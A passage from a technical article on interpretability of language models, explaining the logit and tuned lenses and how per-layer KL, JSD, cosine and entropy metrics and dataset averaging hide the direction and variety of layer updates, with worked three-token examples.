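# Scalarisation in model explanation: what dataset averages of per-layer metrics hide

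## Layer transitions, and the numbers used to describe them

In the study of language models, scalarisation means reducing a change inside a model to a single number. A language model passes a text through dozens of layers before it predicts the next word, and each layer alters thousands of quantities. To study what happens at each depth, researchers usually reduce each layer's changes to one number, such as a KL divergence or a cosine similarity, then average it over a dataset and plot the result. The curve takes little compute to produce and is easy to compare between models, but it omits the direction in which each layer pushes the prediction and any differences between the examples in the dataset. How much these omissions matter in practice is an open question, and answering it requires a precise account of what the numbers measure.

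### From hidden state to prediction

A transformer, the architecture behind GPT-2 and most of its successors, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so that at any depth the residual stream equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. With hₖ for the vector that enters layer k, and Fₖ for what the layer computes:

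hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + Fₖ(hₖ)

After the last layer the model normalises the vector, which brings it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix U. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), where the sum runs over all tokens w

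Adding the same amount to every logit leaves these probabilities as they were. Only the differences between logits count.

Nothing prevents an analyst from applying the last step early. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist did so with GPT-2, in a post titled *interpreting GPT*, and named the technique the logit lens:

pₖ = softmax(U · Norm(hₖ))

In the post's plots, the early layers give nonsense or shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech. The later layers give better guesses, often close to the final distribution long before the last layer. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) calls the intermediate scores pseudo-logits, meaning the scores the model would output if no later layer added anything. The construction has hardly changed since the post. *TRACE* (2026), a method for reducing hallucinations, applies the final normalisation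 and the unembedding at every depth in the same way, with no learned parameters.

The logit lens decodes a vector from the middle of the network as if it came from the end. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this often fails, partly because a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers. Their tuned lens inserts a learned correction, one matrix Aₖ and one offset bₖ per layer, before the usual decoding:

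pₖ = softmax(U · Norm(Aₖhₖ + bₖ))

They train each correction to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's own final distribution. Because the target is the model's output rather than the correct next token, training does not reward the lens for learning things that the model has not learned. Across the models they tried, the tuned lens predicted the text better than the logit lens.

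Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, for a total of about 66 million tokens. For a model of width d, each correction has d² + d parameters. In the largest GPT-2, with a width of 1,600 and 48 layers, the corrections total about 123 million parameters, or 8% of the model. Decoding more than one point per layer quickly increases this number. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) puts it near half the base model's parameter count at roughly six points per layer. Some of the training can be reused, since Belrose and colleagues transferred a lens from the base model LLaMA 13B to its fine-tuned descendant Vicuna with little loss.

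The two lenses are still the usual readouts, meaning maps from an intermediate state to a prediction over tokens. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) opens its chapter on intermediate representations with them. A layer that adds nothing to the vector leaves the logit lens's prediction unchanged, but it may change the tuned lens's prediction, because the tuned lens applies a different correction at each layer. This difference does not settle whether either readout is reliable on a particular model.

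### The update vector

A layer transition is the change from one layer's state or prediction to the next layer's. (Each transformer block contains an attention part and a feed-forward part; the analyses below count the pair as one layer.) The update vector expresses the transition in full, and it comes in two versions:

uₖ = hₖ₊₁ − hₖ, in the residual stream

Δzₖ = zₖ₊₁ − zₖ, in logits, where zₖ = U · Norm(hₖ)

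The residual-stream version is the layer's output Fₖ(hₖ). In the largest GPT-2 it has 1,600 entries, none of which has an obvious meaning by itself. The logit version has 50,257 entries, one per token in the vocabulary. An entry that is high relative to the others marks a token the layer promoted.

Multiplying the first by U gives a slightly different quantity from the second. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this operation under the name direct logit attribution. Normalisation divides each vector by its own size, so the two quantities agree, up to a constant factor, only when the layer doesn't change the size of the residual stream. If a layer exactly doubles the residual stream, normalisation cancels the doubling, so the prediction doesn't change and Δzₖ is zero, but direct logit attribution assigns the layer a large contribution. A paper that reports "logit updates" should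 state which of the two it computes.

### The usual single numbers

Most reductions of a transition to one number use one of four measures. A vocabulary of three tokens (Paris, London and Rome) is enough to illustrate them. In this example, the readout gives logits of (2, 1, 0) before a layer and (3, 1, 0) after it, so the update vector in logits is (1, 0, 0). Softmax gives the probabilities p = (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) before and q = (0.844, 0.114, 0.042) after.

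| Measure | Formula | Usual reading of a high value | Usual reading of a low value | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) ln[q(v) / p(v)] | The layer changed the prediction a great deal | The layer hardly changed the prediction | 0.082 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) | ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = ½(p + q) | As for KL, with a ceiling of ln 2, about 0.693 | As for KL | 0.022 |
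| Cosine similarity | a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), for vectors a and b | The two states point the same way, so the layer did little | The layer turned the state | 0.990, on the logits |
| Entropy | H(p) = −Σ p(v) ln p(v) | The prediction spreads over many tokens | The prediction concentrates on a few | 0.832 before, 0.524 after |

Entropy is computed from a single distribution, so the number for the transition is the change in entropy from one layer to the next, here −0.308. Analysts read such a fall as the model becoming more certain.

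KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. In the example, KL(p ‖ q) is 0.097 and KL(q ‖ p) is 0.082. It also depends on the base of the logarithm, so 0.082 in natural units (nats) is 0.118 in bits. It has no upper limit, and it grows large when the new distribution assigns high probability to tokens that had almost none in the old one.

KL also does not behave like a distance. If another layer applies the same update and raises the logits to (4, 1, 0), that transition has a KL of 0.040. The two steps then add up to 0.122, but the KL from start to finish is 0.214. Adding the KL values of successive transitions therefore does not give the distance the prediction has travelled. *interpreting GPT* includes an addendum on this point. Its author had described the prediction as jumping away from the input and then converging on the output, but withdrew that picture as misleading after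 a reader's comment.

JSD is symmetric and bounded, which makes it easier to average, because no single token can contribute more than 0.693.

Interpreting a cosine similarity requires knowing which vectors were compared. They are usually the residual-stream states before and after the layer. If they are raw logits, adding the same constant to every logit changes the cosine but not the predicted probabilities. Adding 10 to all six logits in the example moves the cosine from 0.990 to 0.999. Subtracting each logit vector's mean from its entries before computing the cosine removes this dependence.

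A "layer-wise KL" can compare each layer with the final layer or with its neighbour. *interpreting GPT* compares each layer with the final one, and so does the tuned lens's training loss. According to *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, most lens methods measure their gap to the final prediction with a token-level KL. This kind of curve shows how far each layer's prediction is from the final one, while the KL of a layer transition shows how much the prediction changed between neighbouring layers. A layer can change the prediction a lot without bringing it closer to the final one, so the two curves can look quite different for the same model.

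### From one token to a layer profile

The standard analysis has five steps.

1. Choose a readout, such as the logit lens or the tuned lens. An analyst who computes cosine similarity on the residual stream skips this step.
2. Compute one number per layer transition, at every token position. This is scalarisation, and the first loss of information happens here: in the largest GPT-2 a vector of 50,257 logit changes becomes a single value.
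3. Average that number over the tokens of each example.
4. Average the results over the examples in the dataset. The second loss happens in the averaging: the mean keeps no record of whether the examples behaved alike.
5. Plot the averages against depth. The curve is the layer profile.

Written out, with m for the chosen measure, N examples and Tᵢ tokens in example i, the height of the profile at transition k is

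M(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ m(k, i, t)

Many analyses instead pool all tokens and take one mean, which gives longer examples more weight. If one example has 10 tokens, each with a value of 0.1, and another has 90 tokens, each with a value of 0.5, the formula above gives 0.30 and pooling gives 0.46.

Either loss can occur without the other. An analyst can scalarise and still draw a separate curve for every example, which shows how the metric varies between examples but loses the direction of each update. Or she can average the update vectors across the dataset, which keeps a direction but hides any disagreement between examples. The complaint that a layer profile hides something is useful only once it is clear which step is responsible, because the remedies differ.

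Recent papers routinely follow this procedure. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) trained language models whose middle layers are narrower than the rest. To see how this shape affects the way predictions form, they decoded every layer of a two-billion-parameter model with the logit lens and computed the KL divergence between adjacent layers. Because KL divergence is asymmetric, they averaged the two directions, which would give 0.089 in the three-token example. They used this average as a proxy for how rapidly the decoded distribution changes with depth. In the middle layers, it was lower for the narrowed model than for the constant-width baseline, and they concluded that the narrowed model's predictions change more gradually there.

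This is a reasonable measure of speed, but a low curve is equally compatible with steady progress towards the final answer and with small movements back and forth. Wu and colleagues partly address this by also plotting the log probability of the target token, which shows direction, though only for that token. This log probability is higher in the narrowed model through much of the early and middle network.

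The second case is further from the standard form because it compares two inputs at the same layer instead of describing layer transitions. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) asked whether a model can represent several candidate tokens at once when its input is a weighted blend of token embeddings instead of a single token. Every 50 steps of a generation, they ran the model once on the blend and once on the blend's most heavily weighted token, and compared the two runs at five depths. Their heatmaps for the reasoning model QwQ-32B show KL divergence, cosine similarity and absolute entropy difference, with each cell averaged over up to 500 mathematics problems. As in layer-transition studies, each metric reduces the difference between two high-dimensional states to one number, and a dataset mean replaces the individual values. The heatmaps do keep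 relative position in the generation as a second axis, which a plain layer profile would average away. However, the absolute entropy difference does not show whether the blend made the prediction more or less certain.

The averages are close to what identical runs would give. Cosine similarity for QwQ-32B is 0.996, with a spread of 0.025, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues infer that the model treats the blend almost exactly like a single token. But cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so if 0.025 is the standard deviation over individual measurements, a minority of them must be far below the mean, with at least some at 0.86 or lower. The mean alone does not reveal these low values. The conclusion may still hold, because they may come from the first layers, where the model has barely processed the two inputs and the KL values are among the largest.

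Jung and Jung (2026), in *Tracing Logit Trajectories Across Layer Depth*, make a general claim out of this sort of worry. They keep the update vectors in logits, aggregate them over a dataset, and report consistent patterns across depth that divergence- and similarity-based baselines "often wash out due to scalarization". This claim needs testing, and it would hold if the patterns vanished from a scalar profile computed with the same readout on the same examples. It would be much less interesting if a well-chosen scalar also showed the patterns, or if they were unrelated to how the model behaves. The word "scalarization" also needs care, because a dataset-level baseline both reduces each transition to one number and averages those numbers over examples. A fair test has to change one of these reductions at a time.

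## What one number per layer transition leaves out

Scalarisation loses information even with one example and one token position, where there is nothing to average. In that case, a layer transition consists of a distribution p = softmax(z) before the layer, an update vector d in logits, and a distribution q = softmax(z + d) after the layer. For small updates, both KL and JSD depend on d only through its variance, so they omit whatever the variance omits.

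### The divergences as a variance

Adding d to the logits multiplies each probability by exp(d(v)) and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

q(v) = p(v) exp(d(v)) / Z, with Z = Σ p(v) exp(d(v))

Putting this into the definition of KL, with the earlier distribution first, gives

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) ln[p(v) / q(v)] = ln Z − d̄, with d̄ = Σ p(v) d(v)

This formula is exact. The quantity d̄ is the mean change in logit, where each token counts in proportion to its probability before the layer. Expanding ln Z in powers of d gives that same mean, plus half the variance, plus terms of third order and higher. The two means cancel, which leaves

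KL(p ‖ q) ≈ ½ Varₚ(d), with Varₚ(d) = Σ p(v) (d(v) − d̄)²

KL(q ‖ p) has the same leading term as KL(p ‖ q) and differs from it only in third-order and higher terms. The average of the two, which Wu and colleagues plotted, therefore also differs from KL(p ‖ q) only in those terms.

The corresponding result for JSD comes from Ying, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Trajectory Energy*, who use the JSD between neighbouring logit-lens predictions to measure how much an input makes a model revise its prediction:

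JSD(p, q) ≈ ⅛ Varₚ(d)

The proof starts from the change in probabilities, ε = q − p. JSD is the average of the KL divergences of p and q from their midpoint, which is ε/2 from each. For small displacements, KL is roughly proportional to the displacement squared, so halving the displacement quarters it, and each divergence is about ⅛ Σ ε(v)² / p(v). To first order, the logit update d changes the probabilities by ε(v) ≈ p(v) (d(v) − d̄). Substituting this into the sum gives the variance of d.

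Both formulas hold only for small updates. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) gives a rough idea of the limit by measuring the effect of random noise added to the hidden state at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. The median KL rose from 0.004 nats at a noise level of 0.1 to 0.099 at 0.5, about the 25-fold increase a quadratic law predicts. Between noise levels of 2 and 5, the same law predicts a 6.25-fold increase, but the KL rose only from 1.98 to 3.78. The paper places the breakdown at a noise level of about 1, where the KL passes half a nat. A layer's update is not random noise, so half a nat is only a rough guide to where the formulas fail.

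### Which tokens gained

In the earlier vocabulary of Paris, London and Rome, suppose all three words start equally likely. The update (+1, −1, 0) then has a mean of zero and a variance of 2/3, so the approximation gives a KL of 0.333 and a JSD of 0.083. The exact values are 0.309 and 0.069. After the update, the probabilities are 0.665 for Paris, 0.090 for London and 0.245 for Rome.

The opposite update, (−1, +1, 0), makes London the most likely city, with probability 0.665. Its KL is also 0.309 and its JSD is also 0.069. The four other ways of assigning +1, −1 and 0 to the three cities give the same two values. An analyst who has only the KL therefore knows how much the layer changed the distribution, but not which city it favoured.

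The match is exact here because the three tokens start out equal and the update is symmetric. In general, the KLs for an update and its opposite agree only to second order. From the same starting point, raising Paris alone by 1 gives a KL of 0.119 and lowering it by 1 gives 0.097, while the second-order approximation gives 0.111 for both. You still can't recover the sign from the KL, because lowering Paris by about 1.12 also gives about 0.12.

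The variance also weights every token by its probability before the layer. Raising one token's logit by 1 gives a KL of 0.120 if that token starts with a probability of 0.5, but only 0.0007 if it starts at 0.001. Ying and colleagues count this weighting as a strength. It is the weighting used by the Fisher–Rao metric, the standard geometry for probability distributions, and it prevents large logit changes from inflating the result when they occur among tokens the model would never predict.

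That argument works well for measuring how far the current prediction moved, but it works poorly for finding the layer where an eventual answer begins to rise. Three successive layers that each raise a token's logit by 1 can lift its probability from 0.1% to 2.0%. The three KL values add up to 0.008 nats, which would be almost invisible on a layer profile next to one transition of 0.309 nats.

The single number also leaves out any shift common to all logits, because such a shift doesn't change the variance of d. It doesn't change the softmax output either, so the omission matters only if an analyst compares a KL profile with the lengths or cosines of raw logit updates, which do depend on the shift.

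### Path and endpoint

Adding the values over all transitions gives one number for the whole forward pass. The sum measures how much the prediction moved, but it does not distinguish progress from movement back and forth. Suppose a second layer exactly reverses the first update. The reversal adds 0.266 nats to the sum, and the prediction ends where it began. (This is less than the 0.309 nats from the first step because KL is asymmetric.) The table compares this case with a second layer that repeats the first update.

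| | (+1, −1, 0), then the same again | (+1, −1, 0), then its reverse |
|---|---|---|
| KL of the two steps | 0.309 and 0.160 | 0.309 and 0.266 |
| Sum of KL | 0.469 | 0.575 |
| KL from start to end | 1.044 | 0 |
| Sum of JSD | 0.101 | 0.137 |
| JSD from start to end | 0.177 | 0 |
| Final probability of Paris | 0.867 | 0.333 |

The path that ends where it started has the larger sum on both measures. The KL values for individual layers can also fail to distinguish the paths. If the second layer's update towards Paris is slightly larger, at (+1.353, −1.353, 0), its KL is also 0.266. The two paths then have identical KL profiles, but one ends with Paris at 0.906 and the other with Paris back at 0.333.

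For JSD there is at least an inequality between the path and its endpoint. The square root of JSD is a metric, meaning that a detour can never be shorter than the direct route. Hence the root of the endpoint JSD is at most the sum of the roots of the steps. The square of a sum of L numbers is at most L times the sum of their squares, so over L transitions, as Ying and colleagues show,

Σ JSD(pₖ, pₖ₊₁) ≥ JSD(p₀, p_L) / L

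In the left column of the table, the bound is 0.177 / 2 = 0.089 and the sum is 0.101. The bound weakens quickly with depth. In a model with 32 transitions, even the largest possible change of prediction, a JSD of 0.693, guarantees only that the sum is at least 0.022, and the sum could be as high as 22. Neither the JSD nor the sum is therefore much use for estimating the other.

Adding up the square roots instead gives a proper path length. The repeated update has a path length of 0.442 and a direct distance of 0.421, so it moved almost directly from start to end. The reversed update has a path length of 0.524 and a direct distance of zero. Reporting both numbers distinguishes the two cases but doesn't show which token gained.

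Partial reversals are common in real models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) reports the cosine similarity between the residual-stream update vectors of every pair of layers, computed over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's update tends to point partly against the previous layer's. The cosine averages about −0.2 and falls as low as −0.4, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. Updates from layers further apart are mostly unrelated or point the same way. GPT-2 and the Phi models do not show the pattern.

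A cosine of −0.2 is large in magnitude for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, where the cosines of random vectors have a standard deviation of only 0.016. The pattern is also present before averaging, as the values for single tokens and layer pairs form a cluster near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1. Models seem to learn it during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%.

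Two updates of length 1 move the residual stream a net distance of 1.26 if their cosine is −0.2, compared with 1.41 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in the same direction. Their lengths sum to 2 in every case. Real layers therefore cancel part of the previous layer's update, rather than all of it as in the example above. Patrawala and colleagues measured this cancellation in the residual stream, so the decoded prediction may not reverse by the same proportion.

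The negative cosine for a layer transition is also a scalar, and it hides the two opposing effects that produce it. A closer analysis found one set of directions in which the next layer cancels its predecessor's output one for one, and a smaller set in which it reinforces that output.

### Cosine similarity between a layer's input and output

*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte et al., 2026) gives the usual layer relevance score as one minus the cosine between a layer's input and output, averaged over tokens and examples. For a single token, the cosine depends only on the angle between the two residual-stream vectors. If the layer only lengthens or shortens the vector, the cosine is 1, however large the change.

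One case for leaving out length comes from *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), which uses angles to detect harmful prompts. It argues that a vector's direction carries the concept and its length only the intensity. It also attributes the growth of length with depth to the architecture, since each layer adds its output to the residual stream. The final normalisation partly supports this view, because it discards length before decoding.

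The cosine similarity between adjacent layers still depends on the growth of the residual stream, because the same size of update changes the direction of a longer stream less. If a layer adds the same update of length 1 at right angles to the stream, the cosine between the stream before and after the update is 0.707 when the stream starts at length 1, 0.995 at length 10, and 0.99995 at length 100.

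*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B grows rapidly with depth. Later layers can compensate by learning larger outputs, but unless they compensate fully, the cosine similarity between the stream before and after each layer drifts towards 1 even if no layer becomes less active. Plotting the length of each layer's update next to the cosine would show this.

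A layer can add substantially to the residual stream even when the cosine similarity between its input and output is 0.95. That cosine corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, which an update at right angles to the stream produces when it is a third as long as the stream. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) nevertheless classifies layers with adjacent-layer similarity above 95% as "idle layers", on the grounds that they contribute little new information.

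The angle also does not show which direction the state moved in. If the residual stream is (10, 0) and its second coordinate decides between Paris and London, updates of (0, +1) and (0, −1) favour different cities, but both give a cosine of 0.995 between input and output. The number of directions at the same angle grows with the number of dimensions, and in the largest GPT-2, which has a width of 1,600, they form a 1,598-dimensional surface.

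Some of those directions affect the output far more than others. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that a transformer can exist in which the layer that turns the state least determines every answer, even when its turn is arbitrarily small. Later layers amplify that turn, while other layers make large turns in dimensions that don't affect the prediction.

### A few dimensions can dominate

A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, and the terms can be very unequal. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured each dimension's contribution to the cosine for 500,000 random pairs of tokens in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In the later layers of these models, one to five of the 768 dimensions dominated the sum. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the average cosine.

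The cause is a large offset in one dimension of XLNet's last layer. That dimension had a mean value of 180, while the others were around zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. When Timkey and van Schijndel left it out, the cosine similarities over the remaining 767 dimensions explained less than 3% of the variation in the original similarities, so the pairs of tokens that counted as similar changed almost completely.

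They also set individual dimensions to zero and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without each one. The dimensions that contributed most to the cosine were not the ones that most affected the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer.

Their pairs were different tokens at the same layer, but the same arithmetic applies to one token at two layers. Suppose one dimension stays at 180 through a layer while the layer replaces the other 767 values with unrelated ones of the same typical size. The cosine between input and output is still about 0.986, so the layer would count as idle under the 95% rule even though it rewrote all but one of the state's coordinates. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) states the general version as a lemma for image models: two vectors that share one coordinate approach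 the same direction as that coordinate grows.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) provides direct evidence that such large values persist across layers. It studied massive activations, the exceptionally large entries that appear in the hidden states of certain tokens. Once one emerges, the token's state keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers, and the direction hardly varies between inputs. A cosine close to 1 is then correct for the vector as a whole but gives almost no information about the small coordinates.

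The 2021 models were small, but newer work finds similar concentration in current ones. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 21 models from four multilingual families and a fifth, OPT, trained mostly on English. In Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, at the layer where one measure of sharing between languages peaks, the average cosine similarity between random pairs of states is 0.99, and two directions account for 98% of the variance.

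Holmström and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to identify the language of a text from its hidden states. In layers of this kind, a classifier that used only the dominant directions did no better than chance, while one that used the remaining directions, which contribute little to the variance, reached 96–99% accuracy.

A high cosine between random states can also have other causes. OPT-6.7B's states also average 0.99, yet it takes 3,477 directions to cover 98% of their variance. The states share a large offset but vary around it in many directions.

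Correcting for dominant directions helps, at least when the comparison is between texts. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested 19 models that turn sentences into vectors, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In the nine models that concentrate their variance in a few dimensions, the best alternative to cosine improved rank correlation with labelled sentence similarity by an average of 0.055. In the other ten, the gain was 0.001. Removing the dominant directions restored most of what cosine had lost, but Parupudi notes that it also removes anything else those directions encode.

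Timkey and van Schijndel recommend a milder correction: standardising each dimension to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before computing the cosine. For layer transitions, unlike sentence comparisons, an analyst must also choose which layer's statistics to use. Standardising each layer by its own statistics removes any shift that the layer applies to all tokens alike, which the analyst may want to count as part of what the layer did. Using one layer's mean and standard deviation for both states keeps the shift.

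### Entropy

Entropy differs from the other measures in that its change has a sign. For a small update,

H(q) − H(p) ≈ −Σ p(v) (d(v) − d̄) ln p(v)

so entropy falls when the layer promotes tokens that were already likely, and rises when it promotes unlikely ones. In the example of the previous section, where Paris already led and gained another logit, the formula gives −0.283 and the exact change is −0.308.

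Entropy changes are signed, so a profile of them shows the reversal that the sum of KL values does not show. The first update lowers the entropy by 0.266 and its reverse raises it by the same amount. But the sum of the changes is always the final entropy minus the initial one, so it doesn't depend on the path between them.

Entropy also doesn't depend on which token has which probability. If a layer turns (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) into (0.245, 0.665, 0.090), the top prediction switches from Paris to London and the KL is 0.421, but the entropy is 0.832 before and after. A fall in entropy is ambiguous for the same reason. Starting from equal probabilities, a layer can lower entropy by 0.266 by sharpening the distribution towards either the right city or a wrong one.

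Entropy does not depend on which tokens have which probabilities. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to use it, since a vocabulary has no natural order and summaries that rely on order make no sense for it. The paper interprets a rise in entropy as the model expanding its set of candidate tokens and a fall as pruning it. Entropy alone cannot justify that reading, because a layer might replace all the candidates with an equal number of new ones and leave the entropy unchanged.

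Two separate checks used candidate tokens, defined as the most probable tokens that together make up 60% of the probability. In the first, changes in entropy tracked changes in the number of candidates in four models, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.88. In the second, neighbouring layers shared a large proportion of their candidates.

These checks make the interpretation much more credible, but they cover only which tokens are in the set, not their order. Suppose a layer changes the probabilities from (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) to (0.35, 0.45, 0.20), and the candidates are Paris and London both times. The entropy stays the same and the overlap is complete, but the model's top prediction has changed.

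### The omissions side by side

The table lists what an analyst cannot recover from each number, even for a single token in a single example.

| Number | What it leaves out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| KL or JSD of one transition | The sign of the update (to second order), which tokens gained, any shift common to all logits, and most movement among improbable tokens | (+1, −1, 0) and (−1, +1, 0) both give a KL of 0.309 |
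| Sum of KL or JSD over layers | Whether the steps build on each other or cancel | KL values summing to 0.575 for a prediction that ends where it began |
| KL or JSD from first to last layer | Everything that happened in between | 0 for the same prediction |
| Cosine between a layer's input and output | Changes of length, the direction of the turn, and changes in small dimensions when a few large ones dominate | About 0.986 after a layer replaces 767 of 768 coordinates |
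| Cosine between successive update vectors | The lengths of the updates, and which parts of them cancel or reinforce each other | About −0.2 on average for adjacent layers in five model families |
| Change in entropy | Which tokens hold the probability | 0 when Paris and London exchange 0.665 and 0.245 |

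## What averaging over a dataset leaves out

An average over a dataset doesn't show whether the examples had similar values. This is true for whole update vectors and for single numbers such as lengths or KL values, and the same identity applies to both.

### The two parts of a mean squared length

Let dᵢ be the update vector of example i at one layer transition, with one token position per example, and let m be the mean of the N vectors. Writing each update as m + (dᵢ − m) and expanding the squared lengths gives cross terms that sum to zero, because deviations from a mean always do. This leaves

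(1/N) Σ ‖dᵢ‖² = ‖m‖² + (1/N) Σ ‖dᵢ − m‖²

The mean squared length of a layer's updates over a dataset equals ‖m‖², the squared length of the mean update, plus the total variance of the updates. The first term measures the part of the update that the examples share. The average gives only the sum of the two terms, so the same value can come from a layer that pushes every example in the same direction or from one that pushes each example in a different direction.

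The identity carries over to KL because half the variance of the update, which approximates KL for small updates, is itself a squared length with probabilities as weights. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026), which concerns vectors added to a model's hidden state to change its behaviour, gives an exact version:

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫₀¹ τ Var_τ(d) dτ

Here Var_τ(d) is the variance of the logit changes d under the distribution after adding only a fraction τ of the update. For logit changes of (+1, −1, 0) and three equally likely tokens, this variance falls from 0.667 to 0.424 as τ rises from 0 to 1. The integral gives the exact KL of 0.266, while the small-update formula gives 0.333.

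A mean KL therefore splits into a shared part and a variance, roughly as a mean squared length does. The split is cleanest when all examples start from the same distribution, because they then share the same token weights. In real data each position has its own weights, and replacing them with an average can lose important information. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) built a single averaged measure of how much a small change in a hidden state would alter the output, and used it to rank directions by importance. The ranking did no better than one based on activation variance alone. The paper attributes this to averaging, which blurs the informative differences between positions.

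Coherence measures how far the examples agree. To compute it, divide each update by its own length, average the results, and take the length of the average:

C = ‖(1/N) Σ dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖‖

The coherence, C, is 1 if all the updates point the same way and 0 if their directions cancel. Unit vectors have a squared length of 1, so C² and the total variance of the unit vectors add up to 1. A coherence of 0.5 therefore means the shared direction accounts for a quarter of the total. Updates in logits need to be centred first, as raw logits do before taking a cosine, because otherwise a shift common to all the logits counts as agreement.

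Dividing each update by its length weights every example equally, which can change the direction of the mean. If nine examples have the update (−1, +1, 0) and one has (+10, −10, 0), the mean unit vector has length 0.8 and points towards London, as most of the examples do. The mean of the raw updates, (+0.1, −0.1, 0), is also correct, but it describes the total movement and points towards Paris. Updates of length zero have no direction, so an analyst has to leave them out and report how many there were.

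Some papers instead report the mean cosine between pairs of examples. If c̄ is the mean over all distinct pairs, the coherence C satisfies C² = 1/N + (1 − 1/N) c̄, so in a large dataset C is close to the square root of c̄. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) used this cosine to check a direction for French text, computed at each layer from 30 pairs of prompts. The agreement between prompt pairs peaked at layer 1, declined through the middle layers, and partly recovered at layers 22–25. Projections of the hidden states onto the averaged direction seemed to show a high similarity at the last layer, but the paper warns that the direction is not consistent across prompts after layer 5. Even when the mean cosine between 30 vectors is zero, their coherence is 0.18, so a small coherence needs to be compared with a baseline before it counts as agreement.

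### Three datasets with the same mean KL

In each of the following datasets, every example starts with Paris, London and Rome equally likely. In the agreeing dataset, the layer gives every example the update (+1, −1, 0), which favours Paris over London. In the mixed dataset, half the examples get that update and the other half get (0, +1, −1), which favours London over Rome. In the opposed dataset, half get (+1, −1, 0) and half get (−1, +1, 0).

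| | Agreeing | Mixed | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean KL, earlier distribution first | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| Mean squared length | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean update | (1, −1, 0) | (0.5, 0, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Squared length of the mean update | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total variance | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Coherence | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| KL between the averaged distributions | 0.309 | 0.084 | 0.020 |
| KL produced by the averaged update | 0.309 | 0.082 | 0 |

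A layer profile has the same height for all three. The mean JSD and the mean change in entropy don't distinguish them either, because both are the same for every rearrangement of +1, −1 and 0.

The layer needs a different description for each dataset. In the agreeing dataset, the mean update matches what the layer did to each example. In the mixed dataset, the mean update matches no example and shows no change in London's logit, although the layer moved that logit by one point in every example. In the opposed dataset, the mean update would suggest that the layer did nothing.

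Statisticians met the same problem with partial dependence plots, which show how a fitted model's average prediction changes as one input varies. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed individual conditional expectation plots, which draw one curve per observation. In its simulated example, the outcome falls by 5 for each unit increase in one input when another variable is negative, and rises by 5 when that variable is positive. Each case covers about half the data, so the average curve is flat and the input seems irrelevant, while the individual curves form two sets of sloping lines.

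Goldstein and colleagues found a milder version of this in data on Boston house prices. The average curve of predicted price against the age of an area's homes was nearly flat, but some individual curves rose and others fell. Colouring the curves by number of rooms suggested a reason, because predictions tended to rise with age where homes had more rooms and to fall where they had fewer. Beneath the curves, they also plotted the standard deviation of the individual slopes, which shows where the slopes differ.

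Partial dependence plots average signed effects, so opposite effects cancel and the input looks unimportant. A mean KL averages magnitudes, so opposite updates don't cancel, and the layer looks as active as one that pushes all examples in the same direction. An analyst can tell these two kinds of layer apart by reporting the length of the mean update alongside the mean length of the individual updates.

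### The order of averaging

The usual analysis computes a KL for each example and then takes the mean. Another option is to average the predictions over examples, before and after the layer, and compute one KL between the two averages. In the opposed dataset, the averaged prediction moves from (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) to (0.378, 0.378, 0.245), and the KL is about 0.020, or 6% of the mean KL of 0.309. This KL is not zero because Rome loses probability under both updates. Averaging the logit updates before computing probabilities gives a KL of zero.

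The inequality between the first two orders always runs the same way, because KL is convex in its two distributions taken together. With p̄ and q̄ for the averaged distributions,

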